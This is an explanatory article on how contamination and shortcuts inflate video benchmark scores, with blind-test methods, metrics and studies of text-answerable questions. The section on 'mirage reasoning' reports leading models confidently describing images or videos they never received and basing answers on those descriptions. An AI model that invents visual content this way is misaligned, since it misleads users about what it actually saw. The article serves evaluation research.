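# Data contamination and shortcut learning in multimodal video benchmarks: how scores are inflated, how to detect it, and how to build tests that resist it

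## What a video benchmark score is and how it can be inflated

A video benchmark is a fixed set of videos with questions about them and an answer key. Researchers use it to measure and compare video models, meaning multimodal language models that take frames of a video, sometimes with sound or subtitles, and answer in text. The model answers every question, a program compares its answers with the key, and the percentage that match is the score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and readers tend to take them as a measure of how well the model understands video.

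That reading holds only if answering correctly requires understanding the video, and sometimes it doesn't. The model's training data may have included the test material, which researchers call contamination. Or the model may be able to find the answer through a shortcut, such as the wording of the question, the position of the right option or a single frame. In both cases the score overstates the model's ability, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

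### How Video-MME turns videos into a percentage

*Video-MME* (Fu, Dai et al., 2024), a benchmark that developers of leading models still report, contains 900 YouTube videos totaling 254 hours. The videos run from 11 seconds to an hour and cover subjects including film and television, sport and everyday life. Annotators with research experience in the field watched each video in full and wrote three questions about it, each with four options. This produced 2,700 items, where an item is one question about one video, together with its options and recorded answer. A second annotator checked that each item was clear and answerable. In one item, the picture shows that day 1 of a trip is May 31, 2021, the narration mentions Yosemite National Park, and the model has to work out the exact date of departure.

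A model seldom receives every frame of a video. Software picks still frames at intervals and passes them to the model in order, along with the question. In the 2024 tests, the number ranged from 4 frames per video for one model to 384 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got one frame per second, or one every two seconds for the long videos. The long videos last 41 minutes on average, so a model that gets eight frames has gaps of about five minutes between them. If it correctly answers a question about something that happened in a gap, it did so without seeing the relevant footage. Sampling is denser now. The 27-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2026 takes two frames per second by default, although a cap on total input size lowers the rate for hour-long videos.

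A model's score depends on whether it is given subtitles. Fu and colleagues had subtitles for 744 of the 900 videos and tested each model with and without them. Subtitles raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by 6.2 points overall, and from 58.3% to 77.5% on long sports videos, presumably because commentators say what is happening. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses accuracy without subtitles as the main number on its *Video-MME* page, while developers often quote the higher score with subtitles.

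The model is prompted to reply with only the letter of the correct option. A program matches that letter against the key, so no person or second model has to judge the answer. The score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by 2,700. Chance accuracy, the score expected from picking options at random, is 25% with four options, so a model that has learned nothing about video should still score about 25%. The correct letters are spread almost evenly over the four positions, so a model gains little by favouring one of them.

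### Scores near the ceiling

In 2024 the best model on Video-MME was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 75.0% without subtitles and 81.3% with them. GPT-4o scored 71.9% and 77.2%. The best open model, VILA-1.5, reached 59.0% without subtitles, and several smaller ones scored around 40%, not far above chance. By mid-2026 the leading models' scores were close together near the top of the scale. The model card of *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists scores with subtitles of 90.0% for Kimi K3, 89.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 89.3% for GPT-5.5 and 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

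Half a point on this test is about 14 questions. At 90% accuracy, the standard error from sampling 2,700 questions is about 0.6 points, so the order of the top three means very little. Benchmark makers call a test saturated when good models' scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. On the project page for a successor benchmark, the Video-MME team describes the scores as "gradually saturating" and says a clear gap remains between users' experience and the leaderboard.

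Saturation alone doesn't show inflation, because scores would also cluster near 100% if models had simply become good at the task. The team makes the stronger claim in *Video-MME-v2* (2026), its paper on the successor, which refers to "inflated leaderboard scores". It cites user experience as support, but this is the team's own impression. Models do score far lower on the new test. *WeMM-Video* (2026), a report on an open-source video model, lists one model with 86.4 on Video-MME and 55.6 on Video-MME-v2. But the new questions are harder by design and have eight options each, so some unknown part of that 31-point drop comes from the added difficulty. Tests in which models never receive the video give better evidence of inflation. In *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of more than a hundred video benchmarks, accuracy on the original Video-MME is 52% with no video, compared with 70% with 32 frames.

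### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model when that model's training data includes any of the benchmark's videos, questions or answers. The same item can be clean for a model whose developers finished collecting data in 2023 but contaminated for the company's next model.

For example, a hypothetical developer collecting training text from the public web might pick up a file containing all of Video-MME's questions and their correct letters. The model may then answer a question with "C" because "C" followed it in the training data. A competing model trained without the file gets no such help, so its score isn't inflated in this way. The videos can also leak, with or without the questions. Fu and colleagues took Video-MME's videos from YouTube, so any developer that trains on YouTube footage may already have some of them.

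This definition of contamination depends only on what was in the training data, not on what the model learned from it. A model may have seen a question once among trillions of words and retained nothing, in which case the contamination did not inflate its score. Discounting a score for contamination therefore requires showing both that the test material was in the training data and that it raised the score.

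### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern in a test that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the item's author wanted to test. Because the pattern is in the test itself, it is there for every model, even one whose training data contained no benchmark items. Some models exploit shortcuts better than others, usually because they know more.

Fu and colleagues caught an example in their own draft questions: "What is the biggest achievement of 10 of Argentina in 2022?" The answer is winning the World Cup, which a football fan or a large language model can give without the video. They searched for such questions by testing Gemini 1.5 Pro without the videos, and sent the ones it could answer back to the annotators. They report that it got under 15% right. This is below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options, which suggests that the model had no options to choose from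 or declined to answer many of the questions. A filter that leaves out the options misses any clues in them, which may partly explain why the no-video score in *Video-Index* is so much higher.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, define a pattern as an exploitable non-visual shortcut if and only if it makes the visual input redundant for a task designed to measure visual understanding, regardless of where the pattern comes from. Their example is a question about the height of a refrigerator in an image. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 centimetres tall, so a model can get close by recalling that range, without measuring anything. The knowledge is true and useful, and a person might well rely on it too, but the item no longer tests measurement.

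For video, the definition of a shortcut has to be wider than theirs, because a model can use the visual input and still avoid the ability being tested. If a question asks in what order a cook added three ingredients, and one late frame shows them layered in a glass bowl, the model can answer from that frame without following events over time. What counts as a shortcut also depends on the test's purpose. Answering from subtitles is a shortcut on a test of visual understanding, but legitimate on a test of following a film with its dialogue.

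Contamination and shortcuts need different remedies. Replacing the videos and questions removes contamination, at least until the new ones leak, but it doesn't remove a shortcut if the new questions are written in the same way as the old ones. They also distort comparisons between models differently, because contamination raises the scores of models that trained on the leaked test items, while a shortcut raises all models' scores, though not equally.

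Contamination and shortcut learning overlap somewhat. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 questions the same way as those in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in video, but from different scenes, and trained a video model on them. The training data contained no test items, so it was not contaminated in the sense used here, but accuracy still rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The model had mostly learned patterns in the test, such as which answers are common.

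Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model answered a question about a famous film through contamination or a shortcut. Suppose an item shows a scene from such a film and asks why a character lies to his brother. The question does not name the film, so a model without the video has no basis for an answer and the item looks sound. But a model given one frame may recognise the actors, identify the film and recall the plot from a review. If the film's footage was in the training data, this is contamination under the definition above. If only reviews and plot summaries were there, no benchmark material leaked and the model used a shortcut through general knowledge. The Video-MME team did not try to separate the two when it built its second benchmark. It removed classic films, television works and the best-known videos of top influencers by hand, because models might remember them. An author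 who wants to keep a film can ask about a detail that no reviewer would mention, which stops a model from answering from reviews but not from memorised footage.

### An older problem with still images

Researchers faced much of this problem with single images about a decade ago. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a picture, and the early datasets let models do well by learning which answers tend to follow which words. If "tennis" is the usual answer to questions that begin "What sport", a model can answer "tennis" without looking. What a model can guess from the wording and general knowledge alone is called a language prior. VQA v2, which Yash Goyal and colleagues published in 2017, countered language priors with balanced pairs, which attach the same question to two similar pictures with different correct answers. A model that ignores the picture gives the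 same answer both times and gets at most one right. VQA-CP later changed the mix of answers between training and test to expose models that had learned the mix. Brown and colleagues distinguish biased training data, which can keep a model from learning to look, from a flawed test, which can reward a model for not looking, however good its training was. They argue that large language models make the old worry pressing again because they have so much knowledge before they see any picture.

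### What a score of 70 can hide

A model's benchmark score can be much higher than its ability to understand video. Suppose a benchmark has 100 four-option questions, and a model can answer 40 of them from the text alone. The other 60 need the video. The model answers 20 of those by watching and guesses at random on the remaining 40. It gets about 10 of the guesses right, so it scores about 70%, although it used the video to answer only 20 questions.

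| Questions | How the model answers | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | from the text | 40 |
| 20 | by watching the video | 20 |
| 40 | by guessing among four options | 10 |
| **100** | | **70** |

Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark of 100 four-option items, 40 of which can be answered from the text alone. It gets all 40 of those right, understands the video in 20 of the other 60, and guesses 10 more correctly. It has therefore understood the video in a third of the items that need it. The usual correction for guessing subtracts chance accuracy and rescales the result: (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) gives 60%, still almost twice the true figure. The correction works only after someone removes the 40 text-answerable items. The model then has 30 of 60 right, or 50%, and (50 − 25) / (100 − 25) is one third.

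In general, if *t* items are answerable from the text, the model answers *w* others by watching and guesses the rest, and each of the *N* items has *k* options, the expected number correct is *t* + *w* + (*N* − *t* − *w*)/*k*. With four options, each further item that a model learns to answer by watching adds only three quarters of a point on average, because it would have guessed a quarter of such items correctly anyway. A second model that answers 30 of the 60 by watching, 50% more than the first, scores 77.5%, only 7.5 points higher despite the large difference in skill.

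A third model understands the videos no better than the first, but it has memorized the answers to 12 of the 40 items that the first model had to guess, because they were in its training data. Its expected total is 40 + 20 + 12 correct answers, plus 7 from guessing at the remaining 28, for a score of 79%. It ranks above the second model even though it can answer only two thirds as many questions by understanding the video. The 40 weak questions raised all three scores and narrowed the gaps between them, so 12 leaked answers were enough to put a weaker model first.

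## Testing a model with the video withheld

The model that scored 70 in the worked example got more than half of that score from 40 questions it could answer from the text, but this can't be seen from the score alone. A tester can look for such questions with a blind test, which gives the model the same benchmark without the videos. Any accuracy above chance on this test is achieved without seeing the videos, so that part of the result is not evidence of video understanding. Anyone who can run a benchmark can also run it blind, without access to the training data or the model's internals. A blind run usually takes much less compute, because a question is much shorter than a few hundred video frames.

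### How to run a blind test

The tester withholds the video but keeps the items, the order of the options, the prompt, the model's settings and the scoring program the same, so that any change in the score comes from the missing footage. If the model normally gets the soundtrack or subtitles, the tester removes those too, because a narrator may state the answer.

A tester can withhold a video by sending only the question and options, or by replacing the video with a silent black clip of the same length. Sending only the text is simpler, but a model that expects a video may refuse to answer without one. A black clip keeps the input in its usual form. If both methods give about the same score, the result probably doesn't depend on how the model handles a missing video.

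A blind test can give a misleading score if the scoring program rejects answers because of their format. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, ran Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash without video on QBench-Video, a benchmark about picture quality. The benchmark's own program scored the run at 17.3%, less than half of what random picking would earn. That program accepts only a bare letter, but the model had written 562 of its 868 answers as a letter in parentheses. A less strict program scored the same answers at 50.8%. The lower score would have wrongly suggested that the text of QBench-Video contains no clues to the answers.

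Many benchmarks mix questions with different numbers of options, so their chance accuracy is one divided by the number of options, averaged over all items. It is 37.3% for QBench-Video, where many questions have only two or three options.

Random variation between runs is small. Piercy and colleagues repeated the no-video run five times on each of six benchmarks, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.16 points on a benchmark with 3,200 items to 1.20 points on one with 454.

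They also scored a guesser that involves no AI model. It applies one of five fixed rules to the text:

- pick the option that shares the most words and short phrases with the question
- pick the longest option
- pick the shortest option
- pick the option least like the others
- pick the option most like the others

When options tie, the guesser gets partial credit, as if it had chosen among them at random. The rules use no knowledge of the world or memory of the test, so any score above chance comes from how the items are written. For each benchmark, Piercy and colleagues report the best of the five rules. This slightly overstates the guesser's performance, since someone without the answer key would not know which rule to choose.

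### Six benchmarks without their videos

The six benchmarks date from 2021 to 2026. Piercy and colleagues, of the company OnDeck AI, used the same items in every condition. In the full-video runs, they gave the model one frame per second, or one every two seconds for the longest videos. The last column below is the retained share, the part of the model's above-chance score that remains without the video. All other figures are accuracy in percent.

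| Benchmark | Chance | Best text rule | No video | Black screen | Full video | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 80.6 | 45.5% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 32.4% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 86.7 | 30.4% |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 84.1 | 26.1% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 68.2 | 25.1% |
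| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 82.6 | 12.2% |

Gemini beat chance without video on all six benchmarks, by between 6 and 28 points. The worst case was EgoSchema, a set of questions about three-minute first-person clips, where it answered nearly half the items correctly. Even on Video-MME-v2, the newest of the six, its blind score was about twice chance. When Piercy and colleagues also hid the question and options and asked only for a letter, accuracy fell to about chance on every benchmark, so the blind scores come from the text and not from a preference for certain letters.

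The text rules beat chance by 3 to 10 points, and the model beat the best rule by about 11 points on average. On Perception Test the model was only 2 points ahead of the best rule, so the text gave it little advantage beyond what a crude word count would provide. On EgoSchema it was 18 points ahead. Some of that lead must come from subtler clues in the wording, and some from general knowledge or memory of the test.

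Scores with a black screen were within 3 points of scores with no video on five of the benchmarks, and 4 points higher on QBench-Video. The black screen may have helped there because QBench-Video tests picture quality, and "underexposure" can be one of the options.

### The retained share

The formula behind the last column is:

retained share = (blind score − chance) / (full score − chance)

For EgoSchema this is (47.6 − 20.0) / (80.6 − 20.0), or 27.6 / 60.6, about 45%. For Perception Test it is 6.2 / 51.0, about 12%. The average over the six benchmarks is 29%. Piercy and colleagues found a similar average, 26%, for an agent that searches a video in several steps.

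If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, the formula gives the fraction of its known answers that come from the text. Suppose, as before, that a benchmark has *N* items with *k* options each, and that the model can answer *t* items from the text and *w* others by watching. Without the video it gets *t* + (*N* − *t*)/*k* right on average, which is *t*(1 − 1/*k*) above the chance score of *N*/*k*. With the video it averages (*t* + *w*)(1 − 1/*k*) above chance. The ratio is *t*/(*t* + *w*). In the example with 40 text-answerable items and 20 that the model answered by watching, the blind score would be 55 and the full score 70. Subtracting 25 for chance from each gives a retained share of 30/45, or two thirds, which matches 40 out of 60.

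Real models often rule out two options and guess between the others, and a video can lead them away from an answer they would have guessed correctly. Small benchmarks add sampling error. On the 500 EgoSchema items in this test, the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the full score to the blind score is 28.2 to 37.8 points. If the full score is taken as exact, the retained share could be about 38% to 53%.

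*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) divides the blind score by the full score without subtracting chance and calls the result the mirage score. On Perception Test that ratio would be 46%, almost four times the retained share, which does subtract chance. Most of the 46% comes from guessing, since a model that picked options at random when blind would still have a ratio of 38% (chance accuracy of 31.6% divided by the full score of 82.6%). Uncorrected ratios are only comparable between benchmarks with similar chance accuracy and full scores.

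The retained share also depends on the model. The *Video-Index* figures for the original Video-MME, 52% without video and 70% with it, imply a share of 60%. The audit that found a 25% share for Video-MME-v2 did not use the same model and setup, so the lower share does not show that the new version has cut the problem by more than half.

### Blind Gap and Visual Gain

A single ratio can't distinguish a test with easy text from a test whose videos the model fails to use. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, therefore report two differences:

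- Blind Gap = blind score − chance
- Visual Gain = full score − blind score

The retained share equals the Blind Gap divided by the sum of the two. Korkut and colleagues measured both on four benchmarks of questions about traffic accidents, using four open-weight video models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and 16 frames per video. These are the averages over the four models, in percent and percentage points:

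| Benchmark | Blind score | Full score | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 53.3 | 48.6 | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 46.9 | 62.6 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 30.9 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| AccidentBench | 30.0 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

On MM-AU, all four models did better without the video. InternVL3.5-8B had the largest drop, from 60.3% without the video to 50.9% with it. To test whether too few frames were the cause, Korkut and colleagues raised the number for InternVL2.5-8B from 8 to 64 and then to 256, but accuracy fell at each step. Every item in MM-AU asks the same question, "What is the cause of the accident?", and a single answer phrase is correct 234 times. Qwen 2.5 14B, a language model with no visual input, scored 51.5%, higher than all four video models scored with the footage, though only slightly higher than one of them. The video presumably lowered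 accuracy because the models interpreted it poorly and gave up good guesses as a result.

The same thing happens with individual questions in better benchmarks. One NExT-QA question is about how a girl picks up food after it is cooked. Gemini answered correctly without the video ("use tongs"), but after watching it answered "with her hands", which the answer key marks wrong.

VRU-Accident has a high Blind Gap and a high Visual Gain. Both the text and the video help models a lot, so deleting the whole benchmark would discard good items. AccidentBench is low on both measures. Its text reveals little about the answers, but its videos run up to about 16 minutes, and a model given 16 frames of the longest ones sees about one frame a minute. Readers can learn almost nothing about the models from a score of 33% with the video included, even though the benchmark would pass a check of the blind score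 alone.

Korkut and colleagues also tested three general benchmarks and found Blind Gaps of 14 to 22 points on each. On the original Video-MME, the Blind Gaps were 14 to 19 points and the Visual Gains were 15 to 21 points, which gives retained shares of 45% to 49%.

A higher Visual Gain doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands video better. After Korkut and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on traffic questions, its Visual Gain on Video-MME rose from 14.5 to 19.5 points, but only because its accuracy without the video fell from 39.1% to 34.1%. Its accuracy with the video stayed at 53.6%.

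Conversely, strong models can show almost no Visual Gain because they already score well without the video. *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,023 questions about training videos for dementia caregivers. Google's Gemma-3-27B scored 84.8% with no frames and 85.1% at its best frame count. Six of the twelve models did better with no frames than with any number of them. Keye-VL-8B (12.5 points) and MiniCPM-V-2.6 (6.7 points) gained the most from the video because they could answer the fewest questions without it, and they still finished behind most of the others.

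Sheikholeslami and colleagues deliberately kept the questions that a model can answer from text, about half of the total, and labelled them as a control, so the overall blind score makes this benchmark look worse than it is. The blind scores for each type of question are more useful. Without frames, Qwen3-VL-32B answered every clinical safety question correctly, but it scored 50%, or chance, on the two-option questions about whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately.

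### The Visual Dependency Gap

A tester also needs to know whether one model ranks above another on a leaderboard because it makes better use of the video. To find out, Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, ran blind tests on twenty models, sixteen open-weight and four accessed through an online service. Every model answered the same 600 Video-MME questions twice, once with the real video and once with a black screen of the same length and resolution.

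Lee defines the Visual Dependency Gap of an item as 1 if the model is right only with the video, −1 if it is right only with the black screen, and 0 if the two results are the same. The average over all items is the full score minus the blind score, so it is the Visual Gain with a black screen in place of missing footage. Scoring each item separately adds detail that the average hides. For the three models that Lee studied most closely, the Video-MME items divide roughly as follows:

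| With the video | With a black screen | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 30% |
| right | wrong | 31% |
| wrong | right | 6–7% |
| wrong | wrong | 32% |

The gap varied widely even among models with similar leaderboard scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 55.2% with the video and 23.7% without, a gap of 31.5 points. A compressed version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 55.7% and 39.2%, a gap of 16.5 points. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B scored 44.0% with the video and 41.5% without, so it could get nearly all of its above-chance accuracy from the text alone.

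Lee then used McNemar's test to check whether differences between pairs of models were larger than chance would produce. The test compares two models on the same items. Items that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which is better, so the test counts only the items that exactly one model gets right. If the models are equally good, each should get about half of those items right.

On MVBench, a benchmark of short clips, InternVL2-8B scored 74.2% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 67.0%. InternVL2 correctly answered 58 items that Qwen2-VL missed, and Qwen2-VL correctly answered 28 that InternVL2 missed. Lee reports a p-value of 0.0003, but recalculating from these counts gives about 0.002, which is still strong evidence of a real difference. When a black screen replaced the video, the models scored 47.6% and 46.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). InternVL2's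 lead on MVBench therefore seems to come from the video.

The same two models showed the opposite pattern on Video-MME. With the video, Qwen2-VL scored 64.4% and InternVL2 scored 60.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). With the black screen, Qwen2-VL was clearly ahead (p = 0.0008). Any lead it had on that leaderboard may well have come from guessing better from the text.

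Lee concludes that accuracy and dependence on the video are separate properties. The data support this, but the tests show it only indirectly. A non-significant result does not show that two models are equal, as Lee points out for another pair, and the pattern on Video-MME appeared in only half of the resampled datasets. Comparing the two models' gaps directly, with a confidence interval around the difference, would be more convincing.

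The gap also depends on the kind of question. For the three main models, it averaged about 41 points on questions about attributes such as colour and about 6 points on questions labelled temporal reasoning. A small gap can mean that the text gives the answer away or that the models cannot extract what they need from the video. The models got 43% to 49% of the temporal questions wrong both with and without the video, so inability explains part of the small gap. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, had a gap of 22.5 points on the same questions.

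Gaps between scores with and without the video are hard to compare across studies. Lee measured a gap of 29.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Video-MME, using up to 32 frames and a subset of the question types. Korkut and colleagues measured 14.5 points for the same model and benchmark, using 16 frames and no black screen. The frame count or the choice of questions could affect the gap, so a published figure means little without those details and the method of withholding the video.

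### Models that describe videos they never received

When asked about a missing video, models often fail to point out that it is missing, as a person usually would. Asadi and colleagues use the term mirage reasoning for cases in which a model describes visual content it was not given, without expressing doubt, and bases its answer on that description. This differs from the more familiar kind of hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a picture it was given.

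They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subject areas, from medicine to geography, and gave them to models without the images. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The descriptions included car number plates, expiry dates and diagnoses of disease.

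Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models on six benchmarks without the visual input. Two were video benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, the latter of which tests understanding of academic subjects. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, by the uncorrected ratio. They stress that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the images was higher than the gain from adding them. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a model that scores 25% by guessing and 49% with the images also meets that condition.

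A model's explanations don't reveal whether it used the video. It may write that a man in a red jacket walks to the door, and choose the right option, after receiving no frames. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in blind runs and those in normal ones, so the check requires comparing scores from the two runs.

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Benchmark builders often look for weak questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three image benchmarks with the images removed, once with this kind of prompt and once with no mention of the missing image. It scored lower on all three when told to guess. They suggest that a model that assumes an image is present draws on patterns it ignores when asked to guess, though they did not examine its internals. The study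 did not establish whether the same happens with video, but the safe choice is to keep the original prompt and not mention the missing footage.

If testers don't tell the models that the video is missing, some models decline to answer. Scoring these refusals as wrong can push the blind score below chance and exaggerate the gap between scores with and without the video. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 23.7% on four-option questions, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, and refusals are one possible reason. Testers should report the number of missing answers separately, as Lee did for Qwen2-VL-7B, which returned no usable answer to 53 of the 600 questions.

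### What a correct blind answer does not prove

A model that answers an item correctly without the video may still use the video when it has it. *ReXSonoVQA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 249 multiple-choice questions about ultrasound scans, with and without the clips. The model answered 105 correctly without the clips, and 97 of those correctly with them. The results don't show whether it answered those 97 from the text again or from the scan. The video clearly helped on other items, since the model corrected 68 of its 144 blind mistakes. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of image models, treats the comparison with a blind run only as a proxy, because the output alone does not show whether the model used the picture.

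A model tested without the video also gets some answers right by luck. If Gemini either knew each EgoSchema answer or guessed evenly among the options, its 47.6% blind score would consist of about 34.5% known answers and 13% lucky guesses, so luck would account for more than a quarter of its correct answers. On Perception Test, the same calculation puts the share of correct blind answers due to luck at about three quarters. Labeling items as "answerable without video" after a single blind run will therefore mislabel many of them. Sheikholeslami and colleagues ran each item five times with the options in a different order and counted it as answerable from text only if the model, GPT-4o, was right every time. With four options, a model that guesses at random would pass that test about once in a thousand tries.

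A high blind score also does not show why the model answered correctly. One LVBench question asks about the colour of the coat that Melania Trump wore to a meeting in Helsinki, and Gemini answered "yellow" without the video. It may have learned this from news reports of the 2018 summit, or it may have seen the question and its answer during training. The text rules separate out part of what comes from wording, but a blind run cannot be used to distinguish general knowledge from memory of the test. Piercy and colleagues therefore do not claim memorization, which requires other methods to show.

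The result of a blind test depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Lee's three main models showed only weak agreement on which Video-MME items needed the video, and just 10.3% of items needed it for all three. On EgoSchema with a black screen, those models scored between 21% and 32%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 48%. Screening the questions with the older models would have let through many that a newer one can answer from text. A blind test should include the strongest language model available and be repeated as models improve.

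Even a strong model can miss patterns in the questions that a model trained to guess the answers would find. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model (3 billion parameters) on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

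## Finding the clues in questions and answer options

A blind run shows how often a model can answer without the video. To repair a benchmark, people also need to know which words gave the answers away. A careful reader can spot some of these clues in a single item. Others appear only across hundreds of items, such as when most counting questions have the same answer, and a person who checks items one at a time will probably miss them.

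### Four kinds of text-answerable question

*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions that models can answer from text into four categories and illustrates each with a Video-MME question that GPT-4o answered without the video.

- **Wording cues.** One question about Spider-Man has vague places among its options, such as "under a car" and "in a factory", and one very specific place: "on the back of a Spider-Man who has four robotic arms". Few people would invent a wrong answer that detailed, so the odd option out is the right one.
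- **General knowledge.** "Which item is not in the makeup bag?" offers a freckle pen, a sponge, a lip balm and a Sleep Master mask. A sleep mask isn't makeup.
- **Elimination.** A question asks why someone hit a car with a hammer. Only one of the purposes on offer makes sense, which is to show how solid the car is. The distractors, or wrong options, are too implausible to tempt anyone.
- **Imagined content.** Asked why a man is angry, GPT-4o correctly chose the option that a woman had called him "moonpie". Zhang, Hwang and colleagues put this down to the model imagining a likely conversation and happening to be right.

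The last label is the least certain, because Moonpie is a nickname of Sheldon Cooper in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and GPT-4o may have remembered the show. The categories also overlap, since the sleep mask is both an odd one out and a matter of general knowledge. They are still useful for choosing repairs. New distractors can fix an item that can be answered by elimination, but one that can be answered from general knowledge needs a new question about something that varies between videos.

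Video-MME contains questions that can be answered without the video, even though its makers screened for them with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues found that the model scored oddly low without the videos because it refused to answer some questions. The screening had counted these refusals as evidence that a question needed the video. When the researchers' prompt told the model not to refuse, it scored 41.4% without the videos.

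They suspect that language models make the problem worse when they write the questions. Their evidence comes from Video-R1-260K, a public training set of 263,071 questions about videos and images. They gave each question ten times to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no visual input, and it was right at least once on 74.5% of the video questions and 33.4% of the image questions. They attribute the difference to the cost of annotating video, which pushes developers towards machine-written questions. This measure is weak because a model that guesses at random among four options is right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. The difference may only mean that more of the video questions are multiple-choice.

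Benchmark release dates give somewhat better evidence. The *Video-Index* audit counts a benchmark as broken if a model with restricted input comes within five points of a reference model that gets the video. Claude Opus 5 broke 17 of 115 benchmarks when shown only the answer options. Adding the question broke 12 more of the 89 benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, but only 1 more of the 26 older ones. The reference model scored far above chance on most of these, so the tests weren't just too hard for it. The audit again attributes the difference between newer and older benchmarks to recent benchmark makers using language models to write or polish items, but it did not directly compare machine-written with human-written items.

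### Training only on questions that need the video

Questions that a model can answer from text alone may also teach it to ignore the video during training. To test this, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini every question in Video-R1-260K without its video or image and removed the 30.9% that it answered correctly, leaving 181,710. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on Video-MME, Video-MMMU and MMVU, a benchmark of college-level questions about videos.

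| Frames per video | Before training | Trained on all questions | Trained on filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| 32 | 56.1 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| 64 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

The model performed worse after training on the full dataset than with no training, but better after training on a filtered subset of about two thirds of the data. The model trained on the subset also kept improving as it was given more frames, as one would expect if it had learned to use the video.

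The comparison has weaknesses, however. About two thirds of the 6.2-point difference at 64 frames comes from MMVU. The benefit on Video-MME is small, where the filtered model scored 63.4%, the unfiltered one 61.2% and the original model 62.3%. The scores for training on all questions are also identical to those the paper lists for Video-R1, an earlier model that had supervised training before reinforcement learning. If the two are the same model, the supervised training could explain some of the drop in scores, because a version with supervised training alone also scored below the original. The experiment also has no run that removes a random 30.9% of the questions, which would show whether it matters which questions are removed.

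Zhang, Hwang and colleagues also had three models vote on which questions need the visual input, and the stricter of two such filters left 147,850 questions. The model trained on those scored 55.7% with 16 frames and 58.2% with 32, slightly below the model trained on questions filtered by GPT-5-mini alone. The researchers suggest that the stricter filter removed too much variety.

### The option in the middle

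Benchmark builders often try to make distractors harder by changing one small detail of the correct answer, but this creates a different clue. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) found it while building *TemporalBench*, a test of fine detail in short clips. People wrote a detailed caption for each clip, and language models produced false versions of it. The video model has to pick the true caption.

Suppose the true caption is that a woman cuts the ginger three times with her right hand and pushes the slices to the left. Each of the three distractors changes one detail, so that she cuts it twice, uses her left hand, or pushes the slices to the right. Three of the four options then agree on each detail, and only the true caption matches the majority on all of them. A model can find it by comparing the options, without the video. Cai and colleagues call such a caption the "centralized" description.

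They confirmed the effect by changing which caption the distractors were derived from. With ordinary distractors, derived from the true caption, GPT-4o chose the true caption 83.3% of the time from text alone. They then kept one false caption and derived the other two distractors from it, so in the ginger example three options would have the woman cutting twice. GPT-4o chose that false caption 66.4% of the time and the true caption 17.7% of the time, which is below chance.

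Their remedy is to split each item into pairs, so that a model compares the true caption with one distractor at a time and neither option is the centre. The model gets credit for an item only if it chooses the true caption in every pair. Cai and colleagues call this score Multiple Binary Accuracy. For an item with *M* distractors, chance accuracy falls from 1/(*M* + 1) to (1/2)^*M*, or from 25% to 12.5% with three distractors. Testers have to ask the paired questions in separate conversations, because the true caption appears in all of them and a model that saw the whole series could identify it by its repetition.

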